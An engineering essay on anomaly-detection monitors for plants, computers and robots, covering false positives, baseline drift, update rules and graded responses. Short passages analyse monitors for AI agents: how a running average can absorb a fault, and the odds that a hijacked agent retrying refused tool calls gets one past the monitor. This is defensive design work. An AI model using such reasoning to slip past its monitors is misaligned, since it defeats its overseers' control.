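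Overall scores can also hide weaknesses in detection. *Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks in the SWaT water-treatment data by their effect on the readings, such as a drift, a spike or an oscillation. A classifier had an average F1 of 85% when it only had to separate attacks from normal operation, but 38% when it also had to name the effect. Part of the drop comes from the harder task, so it does not mean that the classifier missed most attacks of some kinds, but it supports reporting results by category.

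### Detection on a simulator and on a real plant

Engineers learn little about missed faults from a silent run, because few faults occur during it. They often measure detection on a simulator instead, but an October 2026 study by Blakely, of Argonne National Laboratory, suggests that the results can be far too optimistic. Blakely compared 11 detectors on the sodium facility, which has 143 channels of telemetry, and on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process, which has 53.

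The detectors belong to four families. The four classical detectors use distance, principal components, isolation forests and sudden changes. The neural family has an autoencoder and a forecaster. Two other detectors learn which readings depend on each other, and three try to learn which readings cause changes in others.

Blakely inserted disturbances modelled on cyberattacks into recordings of normal operation and scaled each one to the range of the sensor it affected. The main results use the second of four severity levels. At this level, values often lie far from normal but stay within the permitted range, so a simple limit alarm would not react. Seven of the nine disturbances could be applied to both processes.

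Blakely also fixed the alarm budget before seeing any results, at 0.1% of normal samples. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so this budget allows about three false alarms a day. The table shows the share of disturbed samples that the best detector in each family flagged, first on the simulator and then on the real facility:

| Disturbance | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
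|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 100% → 6% | 34% → 1% | 84% → 0% | 100% → 4% |
| Small changes that imitate an operator | 100% → 100% | 1% → 12% | 1% → 2% | 100% → 65% |
| Unstable control loop | 100% → 100% | 90% → 1% | 95% → 2% | 100% → 100% |
| Related readings shifted together | 100% → 100% | 41% → 2% | 100% → 2% | 83% → 9% |
| Sensors that lose precision | 100% → 100% | 79% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 7% |
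| Replayed old readings | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 100% → 100% | 100% → 10% | 100% → 2% | 100% → 17% |

Scores fell unevenly. The best classical detector kept its perfect score on five disturbances but almost completely missed the oscillating flow. The neural detectors' average over the seven rows fell from 49% to 4%. The comparison somewhat favours the classical family because it takes the best of four classical detectors but the best of only two neural ones.

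The ranking of the detectors carried over between the two processes better than their detection rates did. At the 0.1% budget, the rank correlation was 0.65, and about 22% of detector pairs switched order. The correlation is uncertain because there were so few detectors, and Blakely claims only a positive association, not a statistically significant one. A simulator may therefore help engineers choose which detectors to try, but they cannot assume that the detection rate will be the same at their plant.

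The study is weaker evidence about false positives. Blakely set the thresholds on the detectors' training data, so the real rate on new data could be well above 0.1%. One of the two processes is simulated, but they also differ in other ways, so the simulation may not be the only cause of the drop. The recordings contain no start-ups or shutdowns, so the results may not apply to a plant that often changes regime. Blakely expects the more flexible detectors to do better there.

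Blakely's detectors trained on every regime in the recordings, including the transitions, which is a useful design choice for any such test. A detector trained only on steady running would also flag transitions, so it would seem to detect any disturbance that happened during one. These false positives can make a monitor's detection rate look better than it is.

Blakely's work builds on a larger comparison, *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 30 methods, 26 of them based on deep learning, on the simulated process and on recordings from a small distillation plant. The average F1 fell from 0.859 on the simulation to 0.532 on the plant recordings, where no method scored above 0.718. Hartung and colleagues attribute the drop to real sensors that were 5 to 20 times noisier, faults that developed gradually, and plant controllers that partly hid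 faults by compensating for them.

Even the lower scores may overstate performance. In one of the three real data sets, 41% of the test data was anomalous. A monitor that was always in alarm would have an ordinary F1 of 0.58 on it, while the 30 methods averaged 0.538. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Hartung and colleagues use a version of F1 that scores whole stretches of time. But precision would be lower in a plant where faults are rare.

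Different methods performed best in the two studies. Deep learning beat the classical methods at the distillation plant, with a best average F1 of 0.624 against 0.562, whereas the classical detectors did best at the sodium facility. The faults, plants and measures all differed, so neither result establishes which method would work best at a third plant. Hartung and colleagues also removed start-ups and shutdowns from their data, so neither study measures how often a monitor flags rare valid regimes, and engineers have to measure that on their own system.

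### When the monitor may act

The false-positive rate that is acceptable for a monitor allowed to intervene depends on the operating regime, because a false intervention does more harm in some regimes than in others. Engineers can decide for each regime whether interventions would prevent more harm than they cause, using the highest plausible false-positive rate and not just the observed one.

Steady running is the easiest case at the pumping station. A false alarm rate of at most 1.8% of days means about six needless shutdowns a year at worst, and the sump can hold the sewage for a few minutes while an operator checks. For flushes, the limit is 22%, so the monitor might interrupt two or three of the twelve each year, which is acceptable if the operators can repeat them. In storms, the monitor should only warn, because it raised a false alarm on three of nine days and stopping the pumps could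 flood the station. It should also only warn during generator tests, because four tests are too few to justify more.

The monitor also has to catch faults on the real station. To test this, the engineers can insert artificial faults into the station's own recordings, as Blakely did, or stage a harmless fault, such as partly closing a valve. If the monitor rarely catches these faults, even a very low false-positive rate doesn't justify letting it intervene.

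Hofmeyr and colleagues suggest responding more aggressively to anomalies that match a known attack and more cautiously to new ones. A new anomaly may be valid operation in a regime missing from the baseline.

The engineers should decide in advance what would return the monitor to warnings only. One reason would be too many false interventions. If the tolerated rate is 1% of days, three in 30 days would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time. Another would be too many new kinds of episode. If the Good-Turing estimate is 1.2%, five new kinds in the next 100 episodes would have a probability of less than 1%, so the recordings probably no longer represent the station. The monitor should also return to warnings only if it misses a serious fault or if someone finds a fault in its training data.

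Ward and colleagues note that a monitor in long use may need refitting, but 300 clean runs are evidence only about the version that produced them. After a refit, the engineers need new evidence before they let the monitor act again. The same should apply after a change to the pumps, the sensors or the control software.

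## Updating the baseline as normal operation changes

A baseline can pass every test and still cause false positives later, because valid operation changes over time. Engineers call this drift. Parts wear, sensors age, seasons change, and operators adjust settings and install new software. Suppose wear on the pumping station's impellers, the rotating parts that push the sewage, lowers the steady flow by 0.5 litres per second each month. The pumps still empty the sump, so the station is in a valid state. But the monitor's baseline is 40 litres per second, and its alarm threshold is a deviation of 5. After ten months the average flow is 35, so about half of the steady readings raise an alarm.

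The engineers could refit the baseline every month to the previous month's readings. The average flow would then never be more than 0.75 litres per second below the baseline, and the false positives would stop. But a slowly clogging pipe can lower the flow at the same rate. After 40 months the flow would be 20 litres per second, half its original value, and the monitor would not have detected the decline because each refit would have made the lower flow the new baseline.

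### How baselines go out of date

In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 2015 recordings from SWaT, the water-treatment testbed, and set its false-positive rate to 0.1%. On recordings from 2017 the rate was about 1%, or three to four alarms an hour, and the same few sensors kept causing them. Resetting the threshold with 2017 data kept the rate low on recordings from 2019, but the detector no longer caught attacks reliably. A model retrained on 2017 data had the same problem. The 2019 recordings contain few attacks, so this is weak evidence about detection, but a low false-positive rate after an update doesn't prove that the monitor still catches attacks.

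Koistinen and colleagues suggest that a new threshold can compensate for worn equipment or ageing sensors, but that a change in the plant's configuration requires retraining. Software updates count as configuration changes. Locasto, Cretu and colleagues point out in *Post–Patch Retraining for Host–Based Anomaly Detection* that, after a patch, a monitor with the old baseline flags the program's new behaviour and still accepts the old behaviour that the patch was meant to remove.

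### Deciding when to update

Shi and colleagues tested updates with five detectors on three industrial datasets: SWaT, the water-distribution testbed WADI, and HAI, a testbed that connects industrial control equipment to a power-plant simulator. They left the detectors unchanged and updated only the description of their normal residuals. For each moment, they calculated

e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

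where r holds the detector's residuals, and μ and Σ are the average and covariance of its residuals in normal training data. This is half the squared Mahalanobis distance. An update replaces μ and Σ with values from more recent data.

With thresholds that flagged 1% of the training data, four of the five detectors flagged 78% to 80% of later valid readings on SWaT, while GeCo flagged 1.3%. The study does not identify the physical cause. All five detectors monitored the same plant, so the effect of drift evidently depends on what a detector models. GeCo may have done better because some of its equations, such as a tank's water balance, still hold when flows and levels change.

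Shi and colleagues then developed a screening statistic to decide whether a baseline needs an update. It works in four steps:

1. Split the new recording into one-hour blocks.
2. Find the median of e in each block.
3. Divide each median by p/2, where p is the number of residuals. This is the average value of e when the baseline is correct.
4. Take the median of the results.

The engineers keep the baseline if the answer is below 3 and consider updating it if the answer is above 10. Between 3 and 10, the screen is inconclusive.

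With 50 residuals, for example, p/2 is 25. If five hourly medians are 24, 26, 28, 30 and 900, dividing by 25 gives 0.96, 1.04, 1.12, 1.2 and 36. The screen uses the median of these, 1.12, so one very unusual hour does not distort the result. But it uses no labels, so an attack that lasts for most of the recording can look like drift.

Shi and colleagues compared three policies on 15 pairs, each combining one of five detectors with one of three datasets (HAI, SWaT and WADI). They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random attack reading scores higher than a random normal one. The last two columns show how many pairs had an AUC that changed by at least 0.01 compared with never updating.

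| Policy | Mean AUC, all 15 pairs | Mean AUC, 12 pairs not used to set the cutoffs | Pairs improved | Pairs worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.751 | 0.759 | – | – |
| Always update | 0.759 | 0.747 | 4 | 9 |
| Update only where the screen recommends it | 0.809 | 0.805 | 4 | 2 |

Updating raised the AUC of three detectors on WADI by 0.20 to 0.34, but lowered it for all eight detector-dataset pairs that the screen would not have selected for updating. The worst case was GeCo on SWaT, which fell from 0.887 to 0.518 because its baseline was still good and did not need updating.

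The screen used the whole test recording, so an operator could not have made the same decision while the plant was running. No pair scored between 1.94 and 62.5 on the screen, so the study provides little evidence about borderline cases.

The screen also transferred poorly to a distillation plant that works in short batches. Of 17 recordings it flagged for an update, updating improved results on five, worsened them on eight and barely changed them on four. In this pilot, the baseline was refitted every minute to the previous ten minutes of data. The results may have been poor because a batch moves through several phases, so the last ten minutes may not predict the next ten well.

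### How a ten-hour attack became normal

The hourly updates in the main study refit the baseline to a 12-hour window that ends one hour before the update. One attack on SWaT lasted about ten hours and made up about 70% of the attack readings in the test. Seven hours into such an attack, half of the window is attack readings. By the end, the share is three quarters, and the baseline describes the attack better than it describes normal operation.

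Shi and colleagues clipped each residual at its 1st and 99th percentiles before each refit to limit extreme values. Clipping removes the influence of a few outliers, but not of an attack that fills half the window. Koistinen and colleagues describe SWaT's long attack as relatively easy to detect because it disrupts the whole plant. An updating baseline can therefore incorporate even an obvious fault as normal operation if the fault lasts long enough.

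A guarded update is meant to prevent this by pausing during alarms. In the study, the guard skipped a refit if more than 20% of the previous hour's readings exceeded a high threshold, for up to 24 refits in a row. The "always update" policy in the table above also used this guard. For a detector called GDN, hourly updates lowered the AUC on SWaT from 0.814 to 0.771 without the guard and to 0.802 with it. For another, FuSAGNet, the AUC fell from 0.848 to 0.709 without the guard but rose to 0.920 with it. The guard did not help GeCo or TranAD, and TranAD did worse than guessing even before the updates.

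Pausing baseline updates during alarms works only if the fault keeps causing alarms. The pause also needs a time limit, because real drift in normal operation causes alarms too. If a new pump permanently changes the flow, a pause with no limit would keep the old baseline forever.

### Moving only the threshold

Sometimes a stale baseline still ranks readings well, and only the threshold is wrong. Shi and colleagues tested this by keeping the original baseline and setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from a recent 12-hour window. The table shows the results on SWaT, with the share of attack readings flagged first in each cell and the false-positive rate second.

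| Detector | Original baseline and threshold | Original baseline, moving threshold | Guarded updates, moving threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93% / 80% | 16% / 10% | 35% / 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 95% / 79% | 20% / 2.0% | 71% / 1.4% |
| TranAD | 93% / 78% | 1% / 2.2% | 7% / 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 94% / 80% | 71% / 3.3% | 40% / 4.7% |
| GeCo | 69% / 1.3% | 16% / 0.7% | 5% / 1.2% |

For NSIBF, moving the threshold was enough, and updating the baseline as well made both figures worse. GDN and FuSAGNet needed both the threshold change and the baseline update. GeCo did best with neither.

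A moving threshold can absorb a fault much faster than a baseline can. An attack only has to fill 1% of a 12-hour window, or about seven minutes, before its own scores start to determine the 99th percentile. If its scores then stay at the same level, most of them no longer exceed the threshold. This probably explains much of the lost detection in the middle column.

Monitors for AI agents can also learn to treat a fault as normal. The monitor in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) compares an agent's current score with a running average that gives the newest score a weight of 0.25. In simulations, the full method cut the false-positive rate from 4.5% to 0.9%. But after a lasting change in behaviour, such an average moves 90% of the way to the new level within eight updates, and the paper describes no safeguard against learning a fault.

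### Better predictions do not guarantee better detection

An update that makes the model predict normal readings more accurately can also make it detect fewer attacks. Shi and colleagues added a small trainable part to GDN and tested it on HAI, where it reduced the squared prediction error on normal data by 27.3%. With the threshold set to give a false-positive rate of 1%, the original model detected 67% of attack readings. The updated model detected 50% when μ and Σ came from its own residuals, but 72% when they came from the original model's residuals.

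An example with two sensors shows how this can happen. Suppose a better model cuts the usual error on sensor A from 1 to 0.25. Valid operation later drifts, and the error on A returns to 1. Because the monitor divides by the smaller spread, A now scores 4 instead of 1. An attack that affects only sensor B and scores 3 used to stand out from valid operation, but now scores below it. The study does not establish that this caused the result, but the scores of valid readings rose sharply in two of the five test recordings.

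Updating the baseline only on normal data can make detection worse, even when the labels are perfect. In *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) updated autoencoders using only readings that the benchmark labelled as normal. Across 180 tests (20 variants on each of nine groups of datasets), the updates always reduced the error on normal readings, but detection clearly improved in only 90 tests and got worse in 75. On average, detection rose by 45 percentage points on one dataset and fell by 9 on another.

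Nobody has these labels while the monitor is running. When Mao and colleagues instead updated on readings with low anomaly scores, detection clearly improved in only 27 tests. Choosing better data therefore matters, but in half of the tests neither method clearly helped.

Updating only on low-scoring readings also leaves out the false positives, which contain the valid behaviour that the baseline lacks. *CANDI* (Kim, Mok and colleagues, 2026) selects flagged readings that resemble false positives from an earlier set of normal data, and uses them, along with some unflagged readings with moderate scores, to adjust a small add-on to the model. On SWaT, this raised the AUC from 0.827 to 0.889, but updating on readings predicted to be normal did just as well, with 0.891. On one set of server data, *CANDI* reached 0.872, compared with 0.837 for the simpler rule and 0.719 without updates.

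At the pumping station, a flush would not qualify for such an update if it resembled no earlier false positive, but a fault that did resemble one might qualify.

### Limiting how fast the monitor changes

Alcarria and colleagues' spacecraft detector refits its model every month but changes its threshold slowly. It first estimates the threshold that about 1% of scores should exceed, then calculates

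new threshold = 0.05 × estimate + 0.95 × old threshold

and limits the change to 5% of the old threshold. The limit has an effect only if the estimate is more than double the old threshold, because the averaging already keeps smaller changes within 5%.

One bad month can therefore raise the threshold by at most 5%, but twelve such increases compound to about 80%. The limit does not apply to the model, which trains only on the previous month. The detector filters out extreme readings before training, but a fault that lasts all month may still become part of the baseline. Even on the mission where it raised fewer false alarms, the detector flagged 2.3% of normal telemetry, above the 1% target.

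Engineers can limit the total change by comparing each new baseline with the one they originally validated. At the pumping station, they could stop automatic updates once the expected flow has fallen by 5 litres per second. Someone would then have to check whether the impellers are worn or the pipe is clogged.

pH, the monitor that slows down programs when their system calls look unusual, has a different rule. For each program, it keeps one table of normal patterns and a second table of candidates. It checks new calls against the first table and adds their patterns to the second. The second table replaces the first if the user approves it, if the program has run long enough without producing new patterns, or if the program's total number of anomalies passes a set limit. But if more than 12 of the last 128 calls are anomalous, pH empties the second table.

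pH thus accepts scattered novelty as normal and discards training data when anomalies cluster. The reason is that all the intrusions Somayaji and Forrest had studied produced clusters. They recommend a total limit below 10 on a new system, so that it learns quickly, and at least 20 once it has settled, so that it does not learn attacks.

Their own tests show how an attack could get past this rule. Logging in through a backdoor in a remote-access program produced five anomalies, too few to empty the table. With a total limit of 20, the fifth such login would bring the count to 25, and pH would accept the backdoor as normal. An attack through a mail program produced 47 anomalies in a single process and made pH discard the data. Somayaji and Forrest acknowledge the risk that pH could learn intrusions as normal.

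The rule would also work badly at the pumping station. A flush produces hours of abnormal readings in a row, so the monitor would discard every flush and never learn that flushing is normal. Clustered abnormal readings are a sign of danger only where new but valid operation tends to produce scattered ones.

### Asking a person to approve each update

A person can use information that is not in the readings, such as a maintenance record. Locasto and colleagues propose updating a baseline only after a sanctioned change, such as a software patch, and only in the parts that the change affects. They examined 11 security patches and found that most made small, local changes to a program. They had not yet built a tool to update the baseline automatically. At the pumping station, a work order for a new pump could authorise a new expected flow. This does not help with gradual wear, which happens without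 a work order.

A person can also review the false positives. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, studied a factory inspection system that stores small image patches of good products. When the system flags a good product, an inspector marks it as normal, and the system adds the patches that differ enough from those already stored. The correction takes effect immediately, without retraining.

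When the system started with ten images per product, the corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap to a fully trained system. Detection improved for 12 of 15 products and got worse for none. On already trained systems, a review session took about 13 decisions for toothbrushes and 20 for metal nuts. Abbas and colleagues put the labelling effort at 43% of what reviewing every image would take. But they simulated the inspector with the correct labels, so the results do not include human mistakes. A single wrong approval could teach the system to accept a defect, and they expect such mistakes to do the most harm when the system has few stored images.

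Operators cannot review individual readings after severe drift. With one reading per second and a false-positive rate of 80%, the pumping station would produce about 69,000 flagged readings a day. Operators would have to approve whole periods instead, which makes it easier to miss a fault within a period. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) reduces the review work in network monitoring by requiring labels only for traffic that appears to have drifted.

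Engineers can also test a proposed baseline before it replaces the current one. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) examines this kind of comparison for network intrusion detectors. It cites a malware detector that got worse as it retrained on its own unverified labels. At the pumping station, the engineers could run both baselines on the same recent readings and on recordings with artificial faults. They would reject the new one if it raised fewer false alarms only by missing more faults.

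The largest drawback of updating the baseline may be the time that validation takes. Abbas and colleagues write that correcting a model in a regulated factory can take weeks to months, including retraining and revalidation. If the pumping station's engineers require 300 clean days before a monitor may stop the pumps, a baseline they refit every month will never qualify. They could keep the validated baseline in control and let the updated one only issue warnings, but the old baseline's false positives would still stop the pumps. Or they could update less often and accept more false positives between updates.

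## Graded interventions

Even with a careful specification, a tested baseline and regular updates, a monitor will still flag some valid states. Engineers can limit the harm by giving it several increasingly severe responses and reserving shutdown for strong evidence of danger. Somayaji and Forrest argued for this approach in 2000, proposing many small corrections instead of one drastic response, much as the body keeps its temperature steady. Commercial intrusion detectors could already kill programs and block whole networks, but administrators rarely let them because a mistake could cut off a legitimate user.

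At the pumping station, the responses might look like this:

| Response | What the monitor does | Cost if the alarm is a flush |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Records the alarm for a weekly review | A few minutes of reading |
| Slow | Runs both pumps at a lower speed | The flush takes longer |
| Restrict | Lets this flush finish but blocks the next one until someone approves it | A phone call before the next flush |
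| Ask | Alerts the operator on duty and waits for a decision | An interruption |
| Stop | Shuts both pumps down | Operators have to repeat the flush |

The milder responses cause little disruption because the operators can cancel them and the flush continues. They do not lower the false-positive rate, since twelve flushes a year still set off twelve alarms. But if a needless shutdown causes a loss of 50 units and a needless slowdown causes a loss of 5, responding with slowdowns instead of shutdowns reduces the yearly loss from 600 units to 60.

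### Choosing a response by expected cost

The best response depends on how likely a hazard is and on what each response would cost if there is a hazard and if there is not. Suppose the station's engineers estimate these costs:

| Response | Cost if there is a hazard | Cost if the state is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1,000 | 0 |
| Slow | 200 | 5 |
| Stop | 20 | 50 |

If p is the probability of a hazard, the expected cost of a response is

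p × (cost if there is a hazard) + (1 − p) × (cost if the state is valid)

This gives costs of 1,000p for continuing, 5 + 195p for slowing and 50 − 30p for stopping. If the monitor can only continue or stop, it should stop once p exceeds 4.9%, where the two costs are equal. If it can also slow the pumps, it should slow them once p exceeds 0.6% and stop them only above 20%.

The third option therefore makes the monitor react to weaker evidence but stop the pumps less often. The monitor may intervene more often in total, because it slows the pumps in situations it would previously have ignored.

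### Scores are not probabilities

The calculation requires the probability of a hazard, and an anomaly score is not a probability. On the station's original scale, a flush scores 20 and a serious blockage scores 15. If the monitor chose harsher responses for higher scores, it would respond more harshly to the flush than to the blockage.

Engineers can instead estimate p, the probability that an alarm is correct, from past alarms. If twelve flushes and one real blockage trigger alarms each year, p is 1/13, or about 7.7%. Stopping then has an expected loss of 48, compared with 77 for continuing, so a monitor limited to those two options would end every flush. A monitor that could also slow the pumps would do that, with an expected loss of 20.

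One blockage in 13 alarms is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any probability of a real blockage per alarm from 0.2% to 36%. Continuing, slowing and stopping each have the lowest expected loss somewhere in that range. Slowing is a good choice when the probability is this uncertain. At 0.2%, its expected loss is about 3 units higher than that of continuing. At 36%, its expected loss is 36 units higher than that of stopping, compared with about 320 units higher for continuing.

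More information about an alarm can greatly change the probability that it signals a hazard. If the flush command is on, a high flow is almost certainly harmless. If the command is off, the probability of a hazard is much higher than 7.7%.

### Slowing a program down

pH, Somayaji and Forrest's monitor for Linux computers, grades its response by delaying a program's system calls. The delay before each call is

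delay = unit × 2^k

where k is the number of anomalous calls among the program's last 128. The delay applies to every call while k is above zero, even if the call itself is normal. The table uses a unit of 10 milliseconds and assumes that the anomalies come in a row and that no more follow.

| Recent anomalies | Delay per call | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 milliseconds | 2.6 seconds |
| 6 | 0.64 seconds | 80 seconds |
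| 12 | 41 seconds | 81 minutes |

A user would hardly notice the first delay, but long delays cause network connections and other programs to time out, which in effect ends the delayed program. The same formula can therefore produce anything from a brief pause to a shutdown.

Somayaji and Forrest tested pH on three attacks that each gave the attacker full control of the computer. They used a unit of 40 milliseconds and also tried a second response, in which pH refuses to let an anomalous program start another program.

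| Attack | Anomalies | With delays only | With refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a remote-login program | 5, in two processes | The attacker logged in, but the connection was slow | Stopped |
| Memory overflow in the same program | 4 | The attacker gained control, with a delay of 0.64 seconds per call | Stopped |
| Flaw exploited through a mail program | 47 in one process | Stopped by delays of at least two hours | No effect |

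Neither response stopped all three attacks. Delays were too mild to stop an attack that caused only a few anomalies, and refusals did nothing against the third attack because the mail program didn't need to start another program itself. Three attacks are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they show that a response mild enough to be harmless during valid operation may also be too mild to stop an attack.

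In daily use, the delays affected some programs much more than others. Simple programs that run constantly, such as a desktop clock and a battery meter, soon had a settled profile of normal behaviour, and pH then slowed them when the user moved windows around. The web browser and the text editor behaved so variably that their profiles usually never settled. pH never delayed them, so it caused no false interventions but also gave them no protection.

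The most serious trouble came from delaying the program that controls the screen, which could freeze the user's whole session or leave the video hardware in an inconsistent state. Slowing a clock does little harm, but everything else depends on the screen program.

*Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis* (Somayaji, 2002) reports on 22 days of running pH on a home computer. By the end, 161 of the 528 programs used had a settled profile. pH recorded 1,061 anomalies, and the user intervened 49 times, about twice a day, to mark a delay as a mistake. Most anomalies needed no human response, which suggests that the small delays did little harm. However, the user was Somayaji, who had designed the system, and even he switched the delays off for 90 minutes one evening because of a series of false positives.

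Some of the strongest responses were to scheduled jobs. During the weekly maintenance run, the program that archives old log files reached 19 recent anomalies, which the formula converts to a delay of 87 minutes for every system call. Like pH's learning rule, the doubling delay works badly for valid behavior that is rare and produces many anomalies at once. Engineers could cap the delay, but a cap would also protect an attacker.

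Somayaji also made pH's refusals reversible. In early versions, an anomalous program's attempt to start another program failed, and the error could change what the first program did next. Later versions put the attempt on hold for two days. During that time, an administrator can end the program if the alarm was correct, or the user can cancel the hold if it was false and let the program continue from where it left off.

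### A fast alarm and a slower judgement

A monitor can also use the time a mild response gives it to find out whether the anomaly matters. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for drones and other robots. A small language model turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers, and a fast detector compares this list with those from scenes recorded in normal operation. If none are similar, the robot starts a cautious manoeuvre while a larger language model judges whether the anomaly is dangerous.

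The researchers tested the second stage on written descriptions of scenes an air taxi might encounter. Some anomalies were harmless, such as a plane on a known flight path, and others were dangerous, such as a fighter jet.

| Language model | Dangerous anomalies it acted on | Harmless anomalies it acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning step by step | 82% | 28% |
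| GPT-4, answering directly | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 89% | 10% |

The fast detector's threshold was the 95th percentile of its scores on normal scenes, so it should flag about 50 of every 1,000 valid scenes. If GPT-4 then acts on 10% of those, the robot abandons its task about five times instead of 50, and the other false positives cause only a short period of caution. In exchange, the system misses 11% of the dangerous anomalies that the fast detector catches. These language models are several generations old, so a current one would probably make fewer errors.

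The second stage is also slow. On the drone's hardware, the fast detector's language model took 28 milliseconds, while a reply took 3.1 seconds on average from GPT-3.5 and 18.9 seconds from GPT-4. A drone flying at 2.5 metres per second covers about 8 metres while waiting for GPT-3.5 and 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4. By then, it may no longer be able to reach a safe landing place.

To prevent this, the drone constantly plans one route to its destination and one to each emergency landing area. The emergency routes must all begin with the same movements, and this shared part must last at least as long as the language model may take to reply. When the fast detector raises an alarm, the drone follows the shared part, which usually means slowing down and descending. It can still reach whichever landing area the language model chooses. If the anomaly is harmless, the drone resumes its original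 route.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the chosen landing area when the planner allowed for the language model's delay and planned emergency routes in advance. It succeeded in only 23% of scenarios when the planner ignored the delay, and in 15% when it planned an emergency route only after detecting the danger. However, the simulation assumed that the model would reply within 1.5 seconds, and the drone planned only 4 seconds ahead. GPT-4's measured delay would have been too long for such a plan.

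Sinha and colleagues also flew a real drone, using GPT-3.5 for the second stage. An unfamiliar but harmless keyboard on the ground set off the fast detector, and the language model correctly let the drone land as planned. When another drone was already on the landing pad, the model sent the drone to a different pad. These flights show that the system can work, but they were too few to measure how often it fails.

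A second stage does not make up for a poor baseline. In simulated driving, a version of the fast detector that worked directly on camera images flagged 5% of normal scenes. When the researchers removed the test routes from its baseline, it flagged 57%. At that rate, a car would spend much of its time driving cautiously while it waited for the second stage to decide.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to boats that a person supervises from shore. Draft international rules would require such a boat to enter a predefined fallback when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, and to let the operator take over at any time. After an alarm, a model that processes images and text chooses one short, cautious manoeuvre from a list of routes that stay on open water, or holds the boat in place. This response only has to keep the boat safe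 until the operator takes control. On 40 harbour scenes, models that replied within 10 seconds scored nearly as well on understanding the situation as slower ones.

### Backup controllers and switching back

When a Simplex monitor switches to its verified backup controller, a false positive may do very little harm if control returns automatically to the learned controller once the danger has passed.

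Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a safety monitor for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Before the robot drives, they calculate the positions and headings from which each of two backup controllers can bring it back safely. While it drives, the monitor predicts where the robot will be a moment later. The learned controller keeps control as long as at least one backup could recover from there. If neither could, a backup takes over and returns control once the robot is well inside the region where recovery is certain. This margin is meant to prevent rapid switching between the two controllers.

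Having two backups let the monitor intervene slightly later. In simulations with deliberate steering faults, the robot was on average 0.44 metres off its path when a backup took over, compared with 0.41 metres when the monitor had only one of the backups and 0.39 metres when it had only the other. On three real drives through a town, a backup took over about once per drive, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot was never more than 0.41 metres off its path. Jäger and colleagues do not report how many needless interventions the second backup prevented.

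One false positive in their experiments shows the value of switching back. On a circular track, the route planner abruptly changed the planned path, and the monitor wrongly flagged the change as dangerous. The backup took over for one 50-millisecond control step and then returned control.

Choosing how far ahead the monitor looks still involves a trade-off. When it looked only 0.05 seconds ahead on the real circular tracks, the robot strayed up to 11 metres from its path after a deliberate fault. Looking 0.75 seconds ahead kept the robot within 0.69 metres of its path, but made the monitor intervene earlier.

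Automatic return would work badly for the pumping station's original monitor. If the monitor switched off the second pump during a flush because the flow was 60 litres per second, the flow would fall to 40, which looks normal. The monitor would then switch the pump on again, the flow would return to 60, and the pump would keep starting and stopping. An extra margin would not help because 40 is exactly the baseline flow. The robot avoids this problem because its distance from the path measures the danger itself, whereas the flow measures only how unusual the station's operation is, and switching off the pump makes the operation look normal again. The engineers could allow one automatic restart and then require an operator's approval.

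A backup can also respond more mildly. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated self-driving car whose rule-based monitor uses a laser scanner to find obstacles missed by the car's learned software. In an earlier design, the monitor braked to a full stop for any such obstacle nearby. In the new one, it brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest.

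With a harmless obstacle in the next lane, the car completed one of ten routes under the old design and seven of ten under the new one. It hit nothing under either design. The test somewhat exaggerates the benefit because a run ended whenever the car came to a full stop, whereas a real car could drive on. The new design relies on the learned software to identify the lanes. If that software places an obstacle in the wrong lane, the car may release the accelerator without braking when it needs to brake.

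### Refusing a single action

Bansal and colleagues also tested a monitor that rejects an unsafe plan and sends the route planner the location of the missed obstacle so that it can replan. The monitor brakes only if the new plan is also unsafe. In a second simulator, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its own lane.

A monitor for an AI agent can refuse one tool call and let the task continue. Suppose an agent makes 100 valid calls in a run, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. If the first alarm ends the run, about 63% of valid runs will fail. If the monitor refuses only the flagged call, the agent loses one call per run on average and may find another way to do the same thing.

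If the monitor only refuses a harmful call, a hijacked agent can try another. If the monitor catches 90% of harmful calls and each attempt is independent, an agent that makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one past the monitor. Engineers can reduce this risk by stopping the run after a few refusals or asking a person to review it. They would also need to require approval from the start for actions that a later intervention cannot undo, such as deleting a database.

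### When waiting is dangerous

A mild first response helps only if there is time for a stronger one. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

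The software then waited for one second before it acted. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless emergency manoeuvres. During the delay, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the safety driver was supposed to take over, but the driver had been looking at a phone. By the end of the delay, braking could no longer prevent the collision. The software was designed to respond to an unavoidable collision by sounding a warning and slowing the car gradually, and it began to do so 0.2 seconds before the impact.

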